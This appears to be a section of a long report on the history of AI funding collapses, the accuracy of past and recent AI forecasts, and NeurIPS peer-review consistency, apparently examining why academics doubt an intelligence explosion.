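Hutchins (1996) writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years, but he also shows that the decline had begun earlier. Georgetown received no funding after 1963 and the Harvard project ended in 1964, though a group at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Funding was already unsteady before the report. According to ALPAC's figures, grants from the Air Force, the largest funder, fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to about $2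 million in 1964, and dropped to $680,000 in 1965.

Hutchins thinks the committee was unfair in one respect, because it compared the polished sentences of 1954, which linguists had specially prepared, with later translations of ordinary scientific prose. But he agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical. Much as in the familiar story, the researchers promised something, failed to deliver it on time and lost their funding.

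The damage to machine translation's reputation may have mattered as much as the lost money. Hutchins writes that for years people kept quiet about their interest in the field because it was "almost shameful". He was looking back after thirty years and had no survey of how many people felt this way. But researchers at a 1984 conference were still discussing the possibility of "another ALPAC", which suggests that the memory of one unfavorable report can last nearly two decades.

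### The Vietnam War and the Lighthill report

Most AI funding in the United States came from the Defense Department's research agency, known at different times as ARPA and DARPA. During the 1960s the agency gave large sums to a few laboratories, mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and rarely asked for specific results. At MIT, a computer time-sharing project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI.

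The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), dates the restriction on ARPA to a law of 1973. Both say Congress acted because many people thought, during the Vietnam War, that the military had too much influence over university science. The restrictions applied to all academic fields, whether or not their researchers had kept their promises.

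The effect on AI was mixed. According to the National Research Council, military support for some basic research fell quickly, but DARPA had already begun to tighten its control of AI in 1969. Its payments to the three main AI laboratories hardly diminished at first, but its managers now wanted interim reports and tangible results. Researchers felt constrained, and the Council's historians think they partly were.

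In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, to survey the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of research on factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he was far more dismissive of "pure" AI research (Royal Society, *Brain boxes*, 2025). *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey and comments by four other scientists, so it includes both critics and defenders. One of the four was Donald Michie, who ran Britain's most important AI laboratory, at Edinburgh.

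In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) attributes Lighthill's criticism of AI to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems, and to guidance the Science Research Council gave him before he began. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Many accounts instead treat Lighthill as an outsider who found AI's promises empty. If Haigh is right, the report is poor evidence that overclaiming turned an impartial funder against AI.

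But overclaiming still made the field easier to attack. Haigh, drawing on Agar's work, writes that AI researchers had blurred the line between solving a narrow problem and making progress towards general intelligence. This helped them present small results as steps towards that larger goal, but it also allowed a critic to deny any connection between the two.

Historians disagree about how far Lighthill's influence spread. The National Research Council reports that his survey led the US Defense Department to set up its own panel, which raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money from robotics to work with a military purpose, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in particular. Haigh considers it unclear whether an attack on one controversial British laboratory caused any broad international collapse, because Congress was changing the rules for American science at the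 same time.

### A speech programme that may have met its target

DARPA's speech-understanding programme is a more ambiguous case of a broken promise. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers proposed 1,000 words instead, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room about a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for five more.

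At the end of the five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it, according to the National Research Council. But DARPA and the researchers had not agreed in advance how to test the systems, so they argued about whether the results counted. Some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency never funded the second five years. Funding at the same rate would have given researchers another $15 million.

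When asked in 1984 what had gone wrong, Ron Ohlander, a DARPA manager, thought the agency had cut the programme to make room for newer projects. He had not been there at the time and was relying on conversations with people who had. Most of DARPA's other AI work had stayed intact. The programme may have ended because of a missed target, a dispute over testing, a change of priorities, or all three.

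DARPA resumed large-scale speech recognition research in 1984, this time with tests that its managers and the researchers had agreed on beforehand. The National Research Council traces the leading commercial dictation program of the late 1990s to work done at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975. The researchers of the 1970s had been much more wrong about the date than about what was possible.

### Whether the 1970s were a winter at all

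Popular histories describe 1974 to 1980 as the first AI winter. Haigh thinks this idea comes more from online summaries than from scholarship, and he tested it against the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and membership nearly tripled to 3,500 by mid-1978, during the supposed winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The main international AI conference drew almost 1,000 people in 1977, compared with about ten at the 1956 summer workshop where the field began. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer who wrote a history of the field, likewise calls 1975 to 1985 boom years.

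These figures measure interest, though, and the story of the AI winter is about funding. If total funding had stayed flat while the number of researchers grew as fast as SIGART's membership, funding per researcher would have fallen by about 65 per cent, so researchers could have felt much poorer even as the field grew. Many members worked in other areas or simply wanted the newsletter, so the figures don't show how many people depended on AI grants.

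Haigh accepts that some laboratories may have suffered. DARPA's large, informal contracts had gone to only a few of them, so cuts would have hurt those few most. People from these same laboratories gave the keynote speeches, wrote the memoirs and trained many of the next generation's professors, so the field could have come to remember a hard decade that most of its members did not experience.

AI researchers were already sensitive about their reputation during these years of growth. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976), then a young AI researcher, wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He thought his colleagues were defensive about this in public but privately proud of their willingness to explore weird ideas. He saw that pride as justified because he thought the field could not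 advance without exploring such ideas. Half a century later, the doctoral student whom Field interviewed said that academics might see someone who talks about an intelligence explosion as a "crackpot".

McDermott's own complaint was sloppy thinking. Naming a procedure "UNDERSTAND" does not show that it understands anything, and McDermott suggested using a name like "G0034" instead to see whether anyone would still be impressed. Ireson-Paine's summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, says the paper also criticized researchers who treat finding the faults in a program's first version as equivalent to having built the second. McDermott admitted making these mistakes himself. He wanted researchers to stop exaggerating so that AI could stay credible, but he did not ask them to give up its larger aims.

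### The expert-systems boom and the 1984 warning

Funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from interviews with specialists. The best known was XCON, which began with 480 rules and worked out how to assemble computers for each customer of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. One veteran remembered about one new expert-systems company appearing each week.

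Governments joined in, partly out of fear of Japan, whose Fifth Generation project promised computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems and who co-founded three companies in the field, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government spent heavily on expert systems. Britain and Europe started their own programmes, and in 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme, committing $1 billion over ten years. DARPA intended the programme to produce an automated assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles.

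By 1984 some researchers were nervous about the AI boom, and five speakers discussed whether it might end badly at that year's meeting of the AAAI, the main American AI society. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott introduced the phrase "AI winter" to the discussion, saying that "some" people already used it, by analogy with nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war. Later accounts often credit the warning to Roger Schank, who was on the panel, and Marvin Minsky, who was not.

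McDermott imagined that within five years the self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would abandon its project, every start-up would go under and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would then get no money for anything connected with AI, and everyone would hurriedly rename their projects. He called this a worst case and did not think that it or even a milder version was very likely. But he noticed a "deep unease" among people who had worked in the field for more than about four years.

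Schank, a Yale professor, explained how such a collapse could spread. Large companies were setting up AI groups staffed with people who knew little about AI. These groups would disappoint their employers, and the companies' presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials, who would cut research. Schank told the audience that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant", although popular retellings give it a large part in this chain reaction.

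Other panellists doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. John McDermott, who had built XCON and was not related to the chairman of the same surname, argued that customers who get a useful program instead of a miraculous one learn from the experience and usually keep buying. Ohlander expected many failures and a shake-out among companies, but thought that government funding would continue and probably increase.

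### What collapsed, and when

At first Ohlander was right. The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, in millions of dollars:

| Year | All AI research | Basic AI research | DARPA's basic AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 105.6 | 44.1 | 21.6 |
| 1985 | 157.1 | 63.1 | 34.1 |
| 1986 | 252 | 81.5 | 41 |
| 1987 | 257 | 85.5 | 44 |
| 1988 | 274 | 86 | 36 |

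Total spending had more than doubled by 1988, four years after the panel. DARPA's spending on basic research fell by 18 per cent between 1987 and 1988, but growth at civilian agencies made up for it. Academics who relied on federal grants for basic research would have seen funding level off in these years, while the companies around the universities were already in trouble.

DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Haigh writes that several other parts of Strategic Computing also disappointed, although the speech work went well, and that budget cuts under President Reagan contributed to the retreat. DARPA then shifted its computing research towards high-performance numerical work such as scientific simulation. This is the clearest case in the 1980s of a funder turning away from AI after researchers missed prominent targets.

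Lisp machines were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. They worked, but their market collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems became a better buy. A manufacturer could have gone out of business this way even if it had made no exaggerated claims about AI.

The deeper problem with expert systems was that their rules needed constant attention. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain systems meant to save it labour. Few other companies could afford this, and a small change in what experts knew or did could make a system obsolete. Yet companies did not abandon the technology altogether. The National Research Council cites estimates from 1997 that more than 12,000 expert systems were in use and that the North American market was worth roughly $250 million. It considers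 the failure of expert systems as much a matter of unmet expectations as of technical problems. Japan's project ended in 1992 without delivering the conversational computers that had alarmed Feigenbaum.

Haigh, who denies that there was a first winter, accepts this one and thinks it lasted about two decades. Books mentioned AI less than a third as often in 2010 as at the 1980s peak, and between 1995 and 2010 nobody received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in AI. Research funding fell too. DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for its basic AI research along with other work, dropped from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, according to the National Research Council.

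The winter was less severe in universities than these figures suggest. In 1991 the ACM and a partner society listed AI and robotics as one of ten subjects that all computer science students should study, but allotted it only nine hours of lectures. Haigh, a student at Manchester in the early 1990s, found four AI professors and lecturers there who had funded doctoral students and taught a well-established body of techniques. South Korea's AI funding and publications rose steadily while interest in the United States and Britain declined.

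Schank was right that disappointed companies were a weak point. But the spending figures can't show whether company presidents complained to the Defense Department, and DARPA had enough trouble with its own projects to change course even without such complaints.

### How researchers changed their behaviour

The best-documented change is in what people called their work. At the 1984 panel, a manager from a large company said his group was "trying to drop the term 'AI'" and now preferred "knowledge systems" to "expert systems". Another audience member advised young researchers to call themselves computer scientists if AI jobs became scarce, and mathematicians if that failed. Britain's 1980s Alvey programme funded AI research under the name "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". "Expert systems" had itself been a less controversial name for AI, and neural network researchers often described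 their field as machine learning or pattern recognition.

Some of this was concealment, but people also had an honest reason to change the names. As the National Research Council points out, "expert system" implied a level of ability that many of the programs lacked, so users who said "knowledge-based system" were describing the technology instead of the goal. This is close to what McDermott had asked for in 1976. It also makes the behaviour hard to interpret, because a researcher who avoids a grand label may be hiding an ambition or may have decided that the label is wrong, and the paper's title looks the same either way.

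Goals also became narrower, often because funders insisted. DARPA's later speech programmes held annual tests on standard tasks, and good techniques spread quickly between groups. Critics complained that this reduced the range of ideas researchers tried. Applied projects' share of federal AI money rose from 58 per cent in 1984 to 69 per cent in 1988. Young researchers who wanted grants in those years had reason to choose modest, measurable problems even if they didn't fear ridicule.

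The 1984 transcript also contains some direct evidence that researchers warned one another. Schank recalled that Eugene Charniak, another AI researcher, had told him ten years earlier, "you're promising too much". Schank replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, and he called Charniak a wise man. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University recommended listing what AI could and could not do, so that customers would know what to expect. He said colleagues who used to talk about cloning the human mind had frightened him.

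Schank drew a different lesson from his failed prediction. He told the same audience that expectations were too low, because young people were building products and had stopped working on the hard scientific problems. He had also heard that the conference would accept only completed work that year, not unformed ideas. He did not know whether this was true, but called it frightening if so. Someone who remembers the history as he did might want fewer promises and more speculative research, which doesn't fit well with the view that the winters taught academics to avoid big ideas.

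### From funding decisions to professional memory

Budgets and official reports can establish that funders made these decisions, but the evidence on whether the decisions left academics with a lasting caution consists mostly of recollections and remarks at conferences. Hutchins's account of the shame attached to machine translation and McDermott and colleagues' account of the unease of 1984 are good evidence of the mood in their own circles, but not of what professors think in 2026.

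Few academics working today remember these events first-hand. Someone who finished a doctorate at 28 in 1987, the year DARPA gave up on its vehicle, turned 67 in 2026. The doctoral students whom Field interviewed must have learned about the winters from teachers, books or the internet. They may have learned a simplified version, in which the first winter brought the whole field to a halt and every funding cut was a punishment for hype. Mistaken beliefs can still influence behaviour, so academics today could be just as cautious even if Haigh is right about the 1970s.

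Companies suffered at least as much as universities in the 1980s, so memory of those setbacks alone doesn't easily explain why academics are more sceptical than company researchers. Perhaps people whose start-ups failed moved on to other work, while professors stayed and told their students what had happened. If so, academics who trained under someone active in AI before 1990 should be more cautious than colleagues of the same age whose supervisors entered the field later. Records of who supervised whom would make this fairly easy to check.

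The history also differs in an important way from talk of an intelligence explosion, because funders were mostly paying for translations, speech systems and vehicles, and became impatient when these did not arrive. None of the cuts described here followed a claim that machines would soon improve themselves. A professor who calls an intelligence explosion plausible hasn't promised to deliver a product.

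Funders may not separate neighbouring subjects so carefully, however, and scientists have worried about this before. In July 1966, a few months before ALPAC's report came out, Harvey Brooks, who chaired the National Academy's committee on science policy, explained in a letter why Pierce had written a separate statement about money for computational linguistics. People feared that officials who read only the criticism of machine translation would also stop funding other research on language. The senior researchers who contacted Yampolskiy about his paper had a similar worry about AI funding.

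## How past AI forecasts turned out

AI research has a reputation for broken promises because of failed forecasts as well as projects that didn't deliver what they promised. Several of the field's founders wrote that machines would soon match people, but no such machine arrived by the years they named. How much this should count against an intelligence explosion depends on exactly what the founders predicted and whether later forecasters have also expected progress too soon.

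### What the founders predicted

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, wanted to know whether past AI hype was a reason to discount current forecasts, so Muehlhauser (2016) checked the best-known predictions on its behalf. He read or skimmed several histories of AI, then found the original texts to read each prediction in context. He also considered whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate what the famous predictions said.

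Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, said in a 1957 talk that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and write music that critics would value. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

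In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But Simon was describing comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do what it is relatively best at, even if another party is better at everything. People could keep those jobs even if machines could do all of them. The context makes Simon's forecast about employment less extreme, but his technical forecast still looks like human-level AI by 1980.

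I. J. Good is the most relevant early forecaster because he predicted the explosion itself. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that by 1978 a machine would have learned how it was built and designed a better one, at a cost of roughly $500 million. In 1965 he wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000. By 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 16 years in 1962 to 24 in 1970.

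In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, thought machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". This had not happened when he died in 2016. In November 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a bolder prediction to him, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The quotation goes on to describe an intelligence explosion, in which the machine would educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level within months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later.

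Minsky denied having said this, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation made up. The journalist, Brad Darrach, was certainly careless. He misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot hurrying from office to office when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's memory may also be unreliable. He recalled agreeing at the time with his colleague John McCarthy that AI would take between four and 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of either man using such a range before 1977. If Darrach did invent the quotation, one of the most cited failed AI forecasts came from a journalist. Darrach also wrote that many computer scientists dismissed talk of autonomous machines as "cybernetic hoopla". If that part is accurate, computer scientists were mocking such talk before either of the supposed AI winters.

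Some researchers doubted the optimists from the beginning. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, responded to Minsky's bets on a 1961 panel by asking, "Will I live so long?" In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 per cent expected them to take more than 50. Most early AI publications contain no forecast at all. The promises of human-level AI that some people remember as coming from the whole field came mostly from a few famous and unusually confident men.

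Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because early failures had taught them to be careful. The collection of published forecasts he examined contains only three from 1971 to 1992. This is good evidence that failed forecasts changed what researchers said, but researchers may have changed their minds rather than hidden their views.

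### Counting the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked at many forecasts besides the famous ones. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

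Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Experts also disagreed with one another, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala were not surprised that expertise made no visible difference, because people become good at predicting when they quickly learn whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI get no such feedback. They also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected the theory because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

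The clustering of expert predictions gives only limited support to the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the most common range, and Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering weak evidence. Only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, so the collection is better evidence that forecasters disagreed than that they were too optimistic.

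Muehlhauser objects that the forecasters were not very diverse. He used a version of the collection with 65 forecasts and attributed about 70 per cent of them to three groups. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, whose broken promises academics are said to remember. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists that formed on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom a blogger, Alexander Kruel, interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser's categories add up to 75 forecasts, which would make the share 61 per cent.) The people who assembled the collection had ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. If they had known more machine-learning researchers, they might have found quite different forecasts.

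### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Since 2021, forecasters have often underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. By the second year, the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

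A 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters had similar results. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. The participants had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about all technology.

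*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project in which 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations answer monthly surveys. In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected, but the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest. A reader commented that the test then had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

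In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

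The panel had also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving one of them, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, and a 20 per cent chance by 2030. Many of the doubters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). About a month earlier, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove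 it by 2050. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a breakthrough whose date is very hard to predict.

Events given a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so a forecast isn't necessarily mistaken when one does. Forecasts for different scores can also be wrong together, because the same improvement in models raises many scores at once. But a bias towards low forecasts explains the errors more easily than bad luck does. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, so there is little reason to think this bias is limited to universities.

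### Recent forecasts that were too fast

People who expect rapid progress have made mistakes in both directions. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
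| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

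These forecasters overestimated how well AI would repair software and expected far more public concern than there was. But they underestimated revenue by almost half, even though few people expected more from AI than they did.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, depicts AI fully automating programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the scenario's writers estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace they predicted. They had expected a SWE-bench score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, but the speed-up of AI research was behind, mainly because the writers had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. A randomised trial by METR found that open-source developers took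 longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

Some of these forecasters have since changed their minds more than once. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher considered full automation of AI research before 2028 less likely because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he or she had thought quite plausible. Several new models then exceeded the expectations set out on the same site, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. A date that moves by more than a year in three months is unreliable, even if it is reasonable to revise a forecast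 when new evidence arrives.

Progress has also been uneven. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made ten predictions about AI's abilities, which she scored that August. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. AI was far ahead of her expectations in mathematics but still nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. AI research includes both problems with answers that a computer can check and long projects that depend on judgement, so a forecaster could underestimate progress on the first and overestimate it on the second.

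### How much seventy years of failure should count

A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much past failure should lower confidence. If something has happened s times in n trials, and nobody knows anything else about it, the rule puts the chance of it happening on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If each year since the field began in 1956 counts as one attempt at human-level AI, there had been 70 attempts and no successes by 2026. The chance of success in the next year is then 1 in 72, or about 1.4 per cent. The chance over the next ten years is 10 in 81, or about 12 per cent, and over a thirty-year career nearly 30 per cent.

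Early failures lower the estimate much more than later ones. In 1966, after ten years of failure, the rule would have given a 1 in 12 chance of success the following year. Sixty more years of failure reduced this to 1 in 72, and another year would reduce it only to 1 in 73. Someone who knew only this record should therefore consider human-level AI very unlikely next year, but should not rule it out for the coming decades.

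Laplace's rule uses only the number of past attempts, so it gives 1957 and 2026 equal weight, although researchers now have far more money, colleagues and computing power. If the total effort ever put into AI doubled every ten years, the next year would bring as much effort as five average past years, and the rule would give a 6.6 per cent chance of success instead of 1.4 per cent. If total effort doubled every two years, the next two years would bring as much effort as the field's entire history, and the chance of success in them would be about one half. These growth rates are only illustrations, but they show that the result depends on how one counts attempts.

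Laplace's rule also ignores partial progress. A system that can do half of a researcher's job counts as a failure, just as a chess program from 1957 does. The panellists who argued from the slow history of the Millennium problems made a similar simplification, because for most of the 25 years they considered, AI was not capable of a serious attempt. AI had solved none of the problems in that time, so the rule gives it about a 7 per cent chance of solving one in the next two years, not far below the panel's 10 per cent.

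### Dates and the mechanism

Almost all of these forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, whereas the argument for an intelligence explosion is about what happens afterwards. Good's prediction and the one that *Life* attributed to Minsky both failed because nobody built the human-level machine that was supposed to design a better one. For most of the 70 years in the Laplace example, AI could do hardly any AI research, so those years should not be counted as 70 failed intelligence explosions.

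The failed dates are weak evidence against the mechanism. People who badly underestimated how hard it would be to build the first such machine may also underestimate how hard it will be to improve on it. Armstrong and Sotala's point about feedback applies here too, since nobody has seen an intelligence explosion succeed or fail.

Few people have made forecasts that can be scored about whether AI will speed up AI research. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small group of experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed if AI systems first outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how well developers use it. The median expert put the chance at 20.5 per cent and the median superforecaster at 18 per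 cent.

Experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI before, but those errors may not justify raising these numbers. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were most accurate about the near future did not hold consistently different views on long-term risks. A forecaster's error about a mathematics test may be weak evidence that they are also wrong about compounding progress.

Academics can reasonably cite the record of past forecasts to doubt that human-level AI will arrive in 2028. But the record is an equally good reason to doubt a colleague who predicts 2080, and recent benchmark forecasts have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. Past forecasts are a much weaker reason to reject the idea that AI progress would compound. Rejecting that idea requires evidence about diminishing returns and bottlenecks in research, and the failed predictions of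 the 1960s provide almost none.

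## What peer review rewards: experiments and publication rules

Academics with evidence about whether AI progress would compound normally must get it through peer review before colleagues take much notice. The professor who told Field that someone who isn't criticizing doesn't know enough was describing the people who review these papers. If reviewers mark down papers on an intelligence explosion, students have a practical reason to avoid the subject, whatever they believe.

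### How a conference judges a paper

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the NeurIPS review process in 2021 and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers read 9,122 submissions. Nearly every paper received at least three reviews, and its authors had a week to reply before the reviewers discussed the paper. An area chair, who managed the reviews for a batch of papers, then recommended a decision. The conference accepted 25.6 per cent of submissions.

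Reviewers commented on a paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance, but had to sum up their opinion in one score from 1 to 10, with 6 just good enough for acceptance and 5 just short of it. When three papers in four are rejected, one strongly negative review out of three can seriously hurt a paper's chances, so hostility to a subject can matter even if it isn't widespread. If one reviewer in five thought the intelligence explosion was a disreputable topic, about half the papers on it would get at least one such reviewer.

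Review criteria are a more obvious obstacle for speculative arguments. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reproduces the instructions given to NeurIPS reviewers in 2014. Reviewers had to consider whether theory or experiments supported the claims, whether an expert could reproduce the results, and whether the paper advanced the state of the art "in a demonstrable way". They also had to consider whether the paper was complete or "merely a position paper", one that argues for a view instead of reporting a new technical result.

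A paper that measures how well AI agents run experiments could meet these criteria. An essay arguing that AI progress will one day compound, or that it never will, has no results to reproduce and no way to demonstrate its main claim in advance.

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) examined reviews of 182 papers from ICLR 2025 and found that reviewers checked authors' claims against earlier work and often distinguished how authors framed a contribution from what it technically was. An author who calls a program that tunes its own settings "recursive self-improvement" invites this sort of check, which is close to what McDermott wanted in 1976.

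Reviewers seem to like technical novelty. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) used 200 papers from ICLR 2022 and 2023, 100 that reviewers had rated high for technical novelty and 100 they had rated low. The conference accepted 88 of the high-rated papers and rejected 99 of the low-rated ones. Reviewers who dislike a paper for other reasons may also rate it low for novelty, so these figures probably exaggerate how much novelty itself helps.

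### The same papers before two committees

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the NeurIPS review that year, sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with five times as many papers, without telling the committees that any paper had a duplicate. In both years, researchers whose papers were duplicated answered two sets of reviews.

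| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Another committee would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Many of the disagreements were mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and their supervisors about split decisions, 48 per cent of the answers were that the paper was borderline. But on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. They also agreed on only three papers for talks or special mention, out of 29 chosen by one committee and 25 by the other.

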